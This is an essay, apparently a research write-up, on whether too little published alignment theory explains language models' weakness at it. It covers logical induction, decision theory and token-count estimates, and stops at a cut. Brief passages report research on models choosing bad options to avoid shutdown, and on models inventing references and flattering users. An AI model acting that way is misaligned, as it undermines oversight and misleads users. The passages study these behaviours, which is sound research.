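# The small corpus of alignment theory as a limit on language models

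## Alignment theory and how language models learn

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. Much of the field is experimental. For instance, researchers measure how often a model cheats on coding tasks, change something in its training, and measure again.

Alignment theory is the part of alignment research that does not rely on experiments, and it consists of two overlapping kinds of work. Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study agency, decision, abstraction and self-reference, with the aim of understanding what an aligned agent would be. Conceptual alignment research addresses questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle, such as which dangers to expect from systems that do not exist yet. The literature on both is small, and one explanation for language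 models' weakness in alignment theory is that their training data contains too little of it.

The weakness matters because AI companies hope to have AI do much of alignment research. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that a core hope for managing AI risks is that AIs will help people understand their situation, plan ahead and develop safeguards. Their work is a joint project of the research group Redwood Research and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

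### Logical induction

A computer can check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but for someone who has not run the calculation, a probability of one in ten seems sensible. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

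In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to define reasonable probabilities for unproved mathematical claims. Their construction is a market in which every mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner posts prices each day, and the share's price on day n, Pₙ(φ), represents the reasoner's probability that φ is true. Traders buy and sell shares while a slow deductive process publishes theorems.

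A trader exploits this market if the plausible value of the trader's holdings never drops below some fixed floor but rises without limit. A value is plausible on a given day if the theorems published by then do not rule it out. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it. A strategy is efficiently computable if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

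Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process there is a computable way of setting prices that meets the criterion. Prices that meet the criterion converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. They also become accurate well before the proofs are found. If a fast program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits. The work is a partial account of good reasoning, not a usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long.

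### Newcomb-like problems

The research organisation Epoch AI describes a Newcomb-like problem as one in which an agent's decision carries information about what similar agents do, such as copies of itself. The original case comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000.

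Evidential decision theorists treat the choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, so they value taking only that box at about $990,000 and taking both at about $11,000. Causal decision theorists object that the choice cannot change what the box already contains. Whatever it holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so they take both and usually find the opaque box empty.

The same puzzle arises without a predictor. Two perfect copies of one reasoner sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because its choice cannot affect the other copy's choice. The copy reasons the same way, so each receives $1,000.

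Yudkowsky and Soares favour taking one box and cooperating, but they reject the evidential reasoning for these choices because it fails in other cases. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, an evidential reasoner gives up smoking to avoid evidence of having the lesion, and gains nothing by it. They instead propose functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and selects the output that would turn out best. An agent following this theory takes one box, because the predictor uses a model of the function to make her prediction, but still smokes, because the lesion contains no such model.

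Defenders of taking both boxes answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Anyone can invent a case that rewards a bad rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice, whatever procedure led to it, and that every agent is free to make that choice. Running the game would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on who would leave richer. By Epoch AI's count, a benchmark from Redwood Research has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, that have no such answer.

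### What makes research conceptual

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research conceptual if, when somebody has to judge it, neither empirical tests nor formal methods help much, and people can only think about it and argue. The kind of thinking that produced the research doesn't matter. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition because it made predictions that astronomers could test. A biologist who wonders whether an instrument really measures what everyone assumes is also thinking conceptually in the everyday sense, but further experiments can help test that suspicion. Philosophy and speculation about the distant future do meet the definition. So did early arguments about how an AI might come to deceive its developers, until there were models on which to test some of them.

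Agent foundations has parts on both sides of this line. A patient reader can check the proof that a logical inductor's prices converge, but no proof can show that such a market is a good model of a real agent, or that a future AI system will reason in any way like it. Carlsmith argues more generally that formal methods cannot determine whether a definition captures the intuitive idea behind it, so he counts that part of the work as conceptual.

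People disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, without ever feeling that an experiment was what was missing. The powerful agents that the theory describes do not exist yet, and Altair thinks that researchers already have the facts they need and lack only an understanding of them. The precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments. A reader replying to the post objects that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that computation may be a rare case of an idea that formalises neatly. The reader adds that humans and present-day models are available for study, and that researchers need observation to learn how closely either resembles the agents of the theory. That seems right, but even if the theory fit humans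 and current models well, only argument could show, for now, whether it would also fit the systems Altair has in mind.

### Training and the context window

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network a very large general collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network picks up factual knowledge as a by-product. It learns to predict a forum post about logical induction in the same way as any other text from the internet.

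Post-training then refines the result. Developers may continue training on chosen examples of good answers, called supervised fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. The scores can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training on checkable outcomes requires problems and a reliable checker, but not a large stock of human-written solutions. Without such a checker, this method gives the model little to learn from, and Cooper and colleagues observe that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically.

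Everything a model retains from these stages is stored in its weights. The context window is separate from the weights and consists of the text a model can refer to while it produces an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's leading models have a window of a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. *Logical Induction*, at more than 120 pages, fits easily. A model can therefore work from a paper that it barely retained in its weights, although accuracy and recall decline as the window fills up.

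### Five levels of competence

A model can be good at alignment theory on five levels: recalling a result, explaining it, judging an argument about it, proving something with given definitions, and finding useful new definitions. A test of one level may reveal little about another. Logical induction provides an example of each.

Recall means that a model only has to reproduce an answer given in the paper, such as the correct statement of the criterion or the fact that the prices of efficiently listed theorems tend to 1.

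Explaining a definition takes more understanding than reciting it. For example, "Logical Induction" requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices because of sentences like "this sentence is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents, the sentence is true and pays a dollar, so traders profit by buying. At 50 cents or more, it is false, so they profit by selling. If a trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price settles the market. Requiring orders to change gradually ensures that there is a price at which the trader does neither. A model that can explain this should also be able to handle a variant that the paper does not discuss.

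Assessing the main argument that Garrabrant and colleagues make for their criterion takes judgement. They list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and showed that ten more follow. They treat this as evidence that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning. Some of the ten hold only in the limit, so they may not help a reasoner with a deadline. The algorithm also has no way of choosing what to think about, which any real decision-maker needs. But one of the missing properties does not count against the algorithm, because no computable method can end up with consistent beliefs and also become certain of every general claim as its instances are confirmed. A competent judge has to find these considerations and weigh each fairly, without a known correct answer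 to check against.

A proof starts from fixed definitions. To show that prices converge, suppose that the price of φ drops below p − ε infinitely often and also rises above p + ε infinitely often. A trader buys when the price is low and sells when it is high, always holding between zero shares and one. If the orders are smoothed so that they vary continuously, the trader's cash on day n is at least −p + (ε/2)Vₙ, where Vₙ is the total quantity of shares bought and sold so far. Vₙ grows without limit because the trader keeps going from zero shares to one and back. Since the trader's holdings are never worth less than zero, the trader's wealth is bounded below but not above. The criterion forbids this, so the price must converge.

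Someone had to think of the logical induction criterion before anyone could prove theorems about it. The problem of uncertainty about logical facts was recognisable by 1950 at the latest. The classical standard of rational belief is that no bookmaker can construct a set of bets that is sure to take the reasoner's money. That standard is too strict for logical uncertainty, because a bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing a single theorem that the reasoner does not. Philosophers had called for a weaker standard without finding a satisfactory one. In 2012 Abram Demski published a computable method whose probabilities were consistent in the limit. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive set of probabilities, but it turned out that no program could even approximate them. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bookmaker standard but limited the computing time available for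 devising the bets, and their method gives logical statements reasonable probabilities long before they are proved. A proof checker would also have accepted correct theorems about any of the earlier proposals.

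## The argument that too little text holds models back

### Who has made the argument

Abram Demski, whose 2012 method was a step towards logical induction, wrote in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that language models helped him with programming but hardly at all with alignment theory. This puzzled him because both start with a description in ordinary language, which a programmer turns into code and a theorist turns into axioms. He asked several people about the difference, and their suggestions included that models had probably seen far less mathematical philosophy than code and that mathematical philosophy is harder. Demski thought both might be important, but he wasn't sure about the training data, and he wanted to know what exactly made the philosophy harder.

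One reader of the essay was confident that models aren't much use to alignment experts because the field is highly specialised and there is little relevant training data. Someone else found this plausible for philosophical and conceptual work, but pointed out that many people in AI safety also do much ordinary machine learning and mathematics. So the explanation covers at most the theoretical part of the field.

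Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more cautious. He lists data scarcity among the reasons developers might fail to get alignment research at the level of top human experts from AI systems. The field is young, so it has few examples of the work developers want and few experts who can give feedback on a model's attempts. He worries more about evaluation, or whether anyone can reliably tell good alignment research from bad. He counts data scarcity as a practical problem, like the tedious engineering of automating any particular task, and says developers would have to find a way around it. But he adds that this barrier "could prove more fundamental". In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he again called such practical barriers less fundamental, but allowed that they might turn out to be much of the problem.

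Carlsmith mainly discusses models that could already do the research but are hard to get to do it. He says that much of his discussion also applies to giving models the ability in the first place. But that could take far more data than bringing out an ability a model already has, for which a modest set of good examples might be enough. His passage therefore gives only indirect support to the claim that models are weak now because of a lack of text.

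*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* applies the same explanation to philosophy, which it compares with the trouble image generators had in drawing human hands. Developers could fix the hands by adding photographs, and could tell when they had succeeded because anyone can recognise a bad hand. Good philosophical writing is scarce and makes up a small share of the training data. Much of what is labelled "philosophy" is unhelpful, and nobody can quickly produce more of the good kind. But the two cases differ in more than the amount of data, because a bad argument is much harder to spot than a hand with six fingers.

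*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many domains the work combines. Africa observes that the five tend to cluster. If so, a field with little text will often also be one where checking is slow and hard, and we can't tell from models' poor performance there which property is responsible.

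### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument is as follows:

1. Little alignment theory exists.
2. How good a model is in a field depends on how much of that field's text was in its training data.
3. Text from other fields cannot stand in for the missing text.
4. Nobody can make up the shortfall after pretraining.
5. Models are in fact weak at alignment theory.

Therefore the small corpus explains the weakness.

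A count could refute the claim that little alignment theory exists, but the result would depend on what counts as alignment theory. Philosophers argued about Newcomb's problem in their journals for decades with no thought of AI, and including their work would make the corpus considerably larger. Calling the corpus small also requires a comparison, most usefully with subjects that models handle well. If alignment theory turned out to have as much text as some branch of mathematics in which models excel, a lack of text would not explain why they do worse at alignment theory.

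The claim that competence depends on the amount of text would be wrong if developers gave a model more of a field's text and saw no improvement. It could also be true in general but not apply to alignment theory. A model might get most of the benefit from the first few hundred documents on a subject and very little from the next few thousand, and alignment theory might already have more than those first few hundred.

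It is harder to guess whether text from other fields can substitute for text on alignment theory, because alignment theory borrows so many of its tools. For example, the proof that a logical inductor's prices converge follows the pattern of Joseph Doob's proof of a convergence theorem in probability theory, which many textbooks reproduce. A model trained on those textbooks, but on nothing about logical induction, might still find the proof. But no probability textbook contains the logical induction criterion, so for recall, the premise that other fields cannot substitute is true almost by definition. To refute the premise for the other levels of competence, a developer would need a model that did well at alignment theory without being trained on any. Good results in other fields with equally small literatures would also count against it, unless those fields were easier for some other reason.

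The fourth premise looks doubtful if "shortfall" means only that alignment theory is rare within the training data, because developers can then show the model more of what exists. *Logical Induction* fits easily into a context window, and if a model with the relevant papers in context worked as well as an expert, it would hardly matter how few of them it had seen in pretraining. Developers could also continue training on the existing corpus. Demski suspects that a pretrained model needs relatively little text to absorb something new, though he couldn't find figures to confirm this. If the problem is instead that people have written too little alignment theory, neither a context window nor further training on the same papers will supply the rest. Reinforcement learning might get around this, given a way to score the model's attempts, and *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* predicts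 that it will require much less data from the field at the start.

The argument depends on models being weaker at alignment theory than at other subjects, such as programming. If they fell equally far short of experts in every subject, there would be no reason to look for a cause specific to alignment theory. The gap may also be limited to original work. In 2026 a theorist answering the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* described models as good at finding known results and almost always useless for anything new. If that is typical, models are weak at original theory but not at recall. The premise would be wrong about original work too if experts, judging new definitions without knowing who wrote them, found the models' definitions as useful as those of good researchers.

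### What it would mean for text to be the limit

Even if all this holds, more text might not help. Suppose models lack both text and feedback, and either shortage alone would keep them weak. Then adding text without more feedback would change very little, and calling the small corpus the limit would be misleading.

The small corpus of alignment theory limits language models if they would do markedly better at the subject with ten times as much such text in their training data and everything else unchanged. "Everything else" includes the size of the model, the rest of its training data, its post-training and the number of experts who rate its answers. The added text must be new work of the same average quality as the old, so copies and padding don't count. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but it corresponds roughly to a field with ten times as many authors.

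With ten times as much alignment theory, some questions that are open today would have published answers. A model could repeat those answers and seem brilliant to a present-day reader without having become any better at reasoning. To find out whether its reasoning had improved, an examiner would have to ask questions that the added texts also leave open.

Comparing alignment theory with a larger field cannot show whether too little text is what holds models back. A field with ten times as much text probably also has many more experts, and perhaps exercises with worked solutions and settled standards for what counts as a good argument. Models could do better in the larger field because of any of these differences.

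Nobody can train a model on ten times as much alignment theory, because the text doesn't exist, but a developer could remove nine-tenths of the existing text before pretraining and compare the result with a model trained on all of it. If the two were almost equally good, a further tenfold increase would probably achieve little, since extra text usually helps less the more there is already. If the model trained on less text were much worse, that would show that the existing text had helped, but not that ten times as much would help as much again. Because pretraining is expensive, the developer would probably use small models, which might be so poor at judging arguments or finding definitions that the missing text made no visible difference.

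### Missing facts, missing examples and missing ratings

People who complain of too little data on alignment can have three different shortages in mind.

One problem is that the model lacks facts about what the field has established and who established it. When Demski asked for references on very niche topics, the models usually made them up, and he often couldn't tell until he searched for them.

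A model may also lack examples of good reasoning, because published work shows only part of it. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* points out that years of thought can go into a ten-page paper. *Logical Induction*, for example, presents the criterion that worked but omits the failed ones its creators presumably tried. The post therefore treats records of how researchers work as more valuable than finished papers, and suggests keeping the edit histories of drafts, recording meetings and screens, and occasionally having researchers explain aloud what they are doing. On this view, ten times as many finished papers would help less than one might expect, because they too would leave out most of the thinking.

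Expert ratings are the third thing that may be missing. Few people can tell a good argument in alignment theory from a fluent bad one, and raters without that skill are likely to reward fluency and agreement. Carlsmith counts the lack of experts as a form of data scarcity, but adding text to the pretraining data would not fix it. It therefore fits the rival explanation, that the field lacks feedback, at least as well. Hiring more experts might not be enough either, because, as Carlsmith notes, people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

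Each shortage should produce its own mistakes at the five levels of competence.

| Level | Missing facts | Missing examples of reasoning | Missing expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a result | Wrong statements and invented references | Little trouble | Little trouble |
| Explaining it | Failure unless the paper is at hand | Repeats the paper's explanation but fails on a new variant | Smooth explanations that skip the hard step |
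| Judging an argument | Overlooks objections already in the literature | Raises stock objections that don't fit the case | Sides with whoever is asking |
| Proving something from given definitions | Little trouble | Little trouble, since mathematics supplies examples | Little trouble, since a proof checker can do the rating |
| Finding useful new definitions | Reinvents old ones | Many attempts, none of them useful | Some useful attempts, which the model can't pick out |

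Missing facts are the easiest problem to diagnose, because a researcher can put the relevant papers in the model's context window and ask again. If the errors disappear, the model lacked the information, but if its facts are now correct and its arguments are still poor, it lacked something else.

Telling whether a model lacks examples or ratings takes more work. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts to define some concept and an expert reads them all. If none is any good, the model hasn't learned to do that kind of thinking. If five are good but the model rates them no higher than the others, it can produce good work but hasn't learned to recognise it, as we would expect if it lacked ratings. The test needs an expert who can recognise the good attempts, and it may not give a clear answer on questions where experts disagree.

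Some symptoms are weaker evidence than they look. Demski complained that models enthusiastically agreed with whatever he said. A shortage of expert ratings could cause this, but so could a tendency among raters to prefer agreeable answers on every subject. That tendency would affect models in alignment theory however many specialists the field had. Performance on proofs is also uninformative, because a shortage of facts, examples or ratings should not cause much trouble once the definitions are fixed. A model that proves theorems in agent foundations may still lack any of the three. If a model fails at such proofs, its general mathematical ability is the first thing to check.

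### The comparison with human newcomers

People don't need a large corpus on alignment theory to become good at it. Someone with a background in mathematics or philosophy can read a few hundred posts and papers and begin to contribute. The founders of the field had no alignment theory to read, and their education in other fields evidently made up for that. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research organisation Forethought, similarly argues that people presumably know all sorts of things about philosophy, and that AI systems can plausibly mimic whatever makes this possible. That is a reason to think that some AI system could do philosophy, but not that present training methods produce one.

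People learn from far less text than models do, so a few hundred papers could be enough for a student but far too few for a model. A person who reads for four hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 440 million words in twenty years. Developers pretrain leading models on trillions of tokens, thousands of times as much. Yet according to *Large language models are general but not that general*, a typical person can generalise to a far wider range of tasks than a leading model. The article suggests that people may learn continuously from feedback, or may have better internal representations of what they see.

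This answers the objection that what is enough for people must be enough for models, but accepting it means conceding that the corpus is small only relative to how models learn. Ten times as much text might still make models markedly better, so the corpus could be a limit in the sense defined above. But more efficient learning would also help, and if models came to learn as much from a page as people do, the weakness should fade even without new papers.

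The founders of alignment theory are harder for the data-scarcity explanation to account for than the newcomers. If a good general education was enough for the founders, it should be enough for a model, which has read far more mathematics, philosophy and economics than any of them had. A defender of the explanation has to add that models carry less over from one subject to another than people do. That may well be true, but it is close to the premise that text from other fields cannot replace the missing text, which the comparison with the founders was supposed to test. Establishing it takes evidence about transfer in models, and the fact that people need less text is not enough.

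Newcomers also write drafts, talk to people who know the field and find out which of their ideas are bad, so their progress may owe as much to feedback as to the texts. The founders had no established experts to correct them, but they could argue with one another, and Carlsmith remarks that human researchers have to evaluate their own work as they produce it. If models are worse at judging their own work, the founders managed without a corpus because of an ability that models lack, and a larger corpus might not supply it.

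The comparison is also biased in people's favor, because it includes those who succeeded but leaves out others, such as the philosophers who looked for a standard for logical uncertainty and didn't find one. Most people who read the few hundred texts will probably never produce a definition that others use, so a model that doesn't produce one is like most of them. Comparing a model with an able student at explaining results and judging arguments is more informative, because many more people learn to do these things.

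## How much alignment theory has been written

The claim that little alignment theory exists is the easiest of the five premises to test, because others have already done most of the counting. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected all the alignment literature they could find, about 6,000 items.

| Kind of text | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
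| Posts on blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Papers on the preprint server arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Other papers and reports | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| Total | 6,062 |

The Alignment Forum is a curated site where researchers post work they want others to see quickly. Kirchner and colleagues collected every post on it up to March 2022 except event announcements. For arXiv, they started from an existing bibliography, added papers from two others and a newsletter, and removed those that weren't about alignment. They included every post from each blog they judged relevant, so a fifth of the blog posts come from Qualia Computing, which is mostly about consciousness. For comparison, they also collected about 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a larger forum about rationality, philosophy and AI.

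The total of 6,000 overstates the amount of separate work. The newsletter items summarise other people's papers, and many of the reports and blog posts also appeared on the Alignment Forum or were announced there.

Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort 3,201 articles into five groups by topic, based on their titles and opening paragraphs. The largest group, with 988 articles (31%), was what they call alignment foundations, meaning attempts to give the field a formal and conceptual basis. This is close to agent foundations. The group on human values, with 670 articles, must also include some conceptual work, so alignment theory's total share was probably higher than 31%.

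A few people wrote much of the foundations group. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the articles, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and "Diffractor" 44. If none of these were joint work, the five wrote 45% of the group. A model that learned agent foundations from these articles would learn much of it from five people.

### Growth since 2022

Volunteers have kept the collection going, and their *AI Alignment Research Dataset* now holds 14,271 documents. Some of the increase comes from a wider search, which added, for example, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, as well as Import AI, a newsletter about AI in general.

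New writing accounts for the rest, but most of it seems to be experimental. For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats harm to Black people, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Agent foundations made up 17.6% of the safety papers in 2020 (six papers) and 0.6% in 2025 (about eight). Over all six years, the conferences accepted 37 papers on agent foundations, compared with 761 on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

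Conferences are a poor place to look for alignment theory, though. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that theorists tended to publish on the Alignment Forum and experimenters on arXiv, so Silva's count probably misses most of the theory. The annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also covers the forums. Its *Theory* page lists 65 papers for the year to November 2025 across nine research programmes, including ten under agent foundations. The same review lists 34 papers on evaluations of what models can do. The whole list has about 800 links, according to the review's *Methodology* page, so theory makes up roughly 8% of it. That share may be a little low, because the reviewers say they mostly find work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about, and much theory starts out less clear.

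Much larger counts exist, but they include work outside alignment theory. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts the number of AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 at about 30,000. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, includes subjects such as data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness, and hardly any of the articles would teach a model about logical induction.

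### An estimate in tokens

What matters for the data-scarcity explanation is how much of a model's training data this literature makes up. Nobody outside the AI companies can look that up, but a rough estimate needs only four numbers:

share of training data = documents × tokens per document × share that is theory ÷ pretraining tokens

The volunteers' dataset contains 14,271 documents, which take up 472 million bytes. Tokens averaged 3.9 characters across everything that Kirchner and colleagues collected, including LessWrong. At that average, the dataset contains about 120 million tokens of writing on alignment, or about 8,400 per document. If 30% of this is theory, as the 2022 grouping suggests, there are about 36 million tokens of alignment theory.

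The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Alignment theory would then be about one token in 900,000 of the training data. The four-hours-a-day reader from the last section would finish all the alignment theory in about a year.

Each of the four numbers could be badly wrong. The table shows what happens to the result, one token in 900,000, when one of them changes by a factor of ten and the others stay the same.

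| Assumption | Value used | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 14,271 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 90,000 |
| Tokens per document | 8,400 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 90,000 |
| Share that is theory | 30% | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 275,000 (at 100%, the most possible) |
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 9 million |

Of the figures in this estimate, the share that is theory is the most likely to be far too high. It comes from 2022, and if newer work looks like the conference papers or the *Shallow Review*, the true figure for recent years is between 1% and 10%. The file sizes in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* also suggest that the share is too high. The file for the Alignment Forum, where theory is most common, is 80 million bytes, or about 20 million tokens. Even if every post in it were theory, the other sources would have to supply another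 16 million tokens for the estimate to hold.

The estimate is unlikely to be ten times too low, because that would mean 1.2 billion tokens of writing on alignment, and all of LessWrong is much smaller than that. A copy of the site from May 2026, *lesswrong 260509*, contains 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106. Together they contain 157 million words, or about 260 million tokens at the ratio of tokens to words that Kirchner and colleagues found. Even if every word counted as alignment theory, including the posts on dieting and dating, the share would be only one token in 130,000. A much higher count would have to include philosophy journals and textbooks on probability and game theory, and then the argument would be about transfer from other fields.

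The size of the training run matters less. Motif 3, a smaller model, was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would make the share one in 350,000. The leading American companies don't publish their figures. Token counts also depend on how developers split the text. Motif's 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion if its developers had split the text as other developers do, but a difference of a fifth hardly matters here.

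So the first premise holds if "little" means a small share of what a model reads. It looks weaker if we count documents. Thirty per cent of 14,271 is about 4,300, far more than the few hundred that might already give a model most of the benefit. But those 4,300 documents cover many topics, and there may be only a few on a narrow one, such as how a logical inductor should treat statements about its own prices.

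### Why the share can mislead

Developers do not use each document exactly once or treat all documents alike, although the calculation assumes that they do. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture of sources that the developers adjusted continuously during training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in stages, each with its own mixture of categories such as academic papers and instructions. The first stage used 6.4 trillion tokens and the last used 0.14 trillion. If a developer put all 36 million tokens of alignment theory into a stage as small as the last one, the theory would make up about one token in 4,000.

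Even ten copies of the whole corpus would come to only 360 million tokens, about a thousandth of one per cent of DeepSeek's total. A developer could therefore make alignment theory far more prominent in the training data than it is on the internet without noticeably crowding out anything else.

Developers can also remove text from the training data, and they now have a reason to remove writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They asked the models what an AI assistant would do in situations where bad behaviour would help it, for example to avoid being shut down. On one set of questions, the models trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, and those trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. Alignment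 theory is full of AIs that deceive people and resist shutdown, so a filter of this kind would probably remove a lot of it. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs brought the rate down to 9%, and Tice and colleagues recommend this over filtering, though a company might do both.

It isn't certain that the forums are in the training data. Someone in the discussion *Are LLMs being trained using LessWrong text* points out that Claude seems to have learned about LessWrong, but could have done so from other sites that mention it.

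Second-hand text of this kind is the other reason to distrust the raw share. Tice and colleagues used a broad filter that flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and science-fiction villains such as HAL 9000. If other developers' data is similar, a model is trained on tens of thousands of tokens of other writing about AI for every token of alignment theory. Most of this writing has nothing to do with the theory, but some of it repeats the best-known ideas. An article that explains Newcomb's problem to the public usually only describes the boxes and says that some people take one and some take two. A model trained on a thousand such articles will be able to recite the puzzle, but the argument about lesions and smoking will have appeared in its data less often, perhaps never.

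The raw share therefore understates how often a model is trained on the field's famous ideas, but it may be about right for the detailed arguments. If so, models would score higher on tests of recall than on tests of judgement, even if the tests did not differ in any other way.

### What finished texts leave out

Alignment theory has a small corpus, and its finished papers also leave out most of the thinking behind them. For example, the proof that a logical inductor's prices converge doesn't include whether anyone first tried it without smoothing the trader's orders, or how long they took to see the problem.

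Much of the discussion also happens out of public view. Kirchner and colleagues mention informal talks, instant messages, and notes and manuscripts that researchers share with only some colleagues. The *Shallow Review* also leaves out private documents and chat servers, and its compilers say that relying on public information makes their picture incomplete by an unknown amount.

LessWrong's comments contain about 96 million words and its posts only 61 million, so most of the text on the site is people answering one another. Commenters raise objections, authors defend their posts or concede, and commenters have formally retracted more than 10,000 of their own comments. These exchanges are the closest thing to a public record of people changing their minds about alignment, though most of the comments are about other subjects and half are no longer than 60 words. The volunteers' dataset stores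 the number of comments on each post but not their text, so a model trained on it learns from the arguments without the replies.

### Recording researchers at work

The Effective Altruism Forum proposal mentioned in the last section, that alignment researchers record how they work, is meant to fill this gap. One way to use a document's edit history would be to train a model to predict, from a half-finished draft, what the author will delete or insert next. If the history includes reviewers' comments, the training data would also show how the author responds to criticism. A loose precedent is an OpenAI system that learned to play the computer game Minecraft from videos of people playing it.

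Two further reasons support the proposal. If alignment researchers kept such records and other scientists didn't, AI might speed up alignment research before it sped up the work of making AI more powerful. A model that imitates researchers may also be less likely to cheat than one that learns to get high ratings. This second reason is somewhat weaker now, since developers use a great deal of reinforcement learning on their leading models anyway. It could still support the proposal's suggestion to train models to imitate people for as long as possible and use ratings only at the end.

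The burden of recording research varies a lot with the method. Google Docs keeps an edit history automatically, so saving it takes almost no effort. Talking through one's work takes more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that an hour of normal work would take him 10 to 20% longer if he had to explain it aloud. Recording every keystroke would bother many people, and recording a meeting requires the consent of everyone in it. Stolen recordings would expose unpublished research and private conversations. Another worry in the proposal is that the field would put off newcomers if it came to expect constant surveillance of its members.

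If 100 theorists each recorded an hour of talk on 250 days a year, at 100 words a minute, they would produce 150 million words a year. That is about 250 million tokens, or seven times the estimate for all the alignment theory ever published. The recordings would contain less than seven times as much theory, because people repeat themselves and use filler words, and an hour of talk may contain one idea. The calculation also assumes that 100 theorists would agree to be recorded. But it suggests that the supply of text depends partly on what researchers choose to keep, and that a field this small could expand its records quickly.

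Hardly anyone seems to have recorded their research in order to train a model. When the proposal appeared, its author knew of no researchers in any science who were doing so, and Nanda had made his film for human students. The *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, a 2022 competition, came closer. It asked for examples of tasks that an AI system might do for an alignment researcher, such as answering questions about a paper, and favoured those that showed the reasoning as well as the answer. But contestants made up these examples for the competition, so they aren't records of real research. No larger public collection appears to exist. An AI company could privately assemble one from its own employees' drafts, messages and meetings, so outsiders can't rule out that a model has already learned from such records.

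## How rarity in the training data affects what a model knows

A share of one token in 900,000 can explain models' weakness at alignment theory only if models do worse on subjects that are rare in their training data. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, such as which city a poet came from. These have a single right answer, and researchers can count the documents that contain it.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

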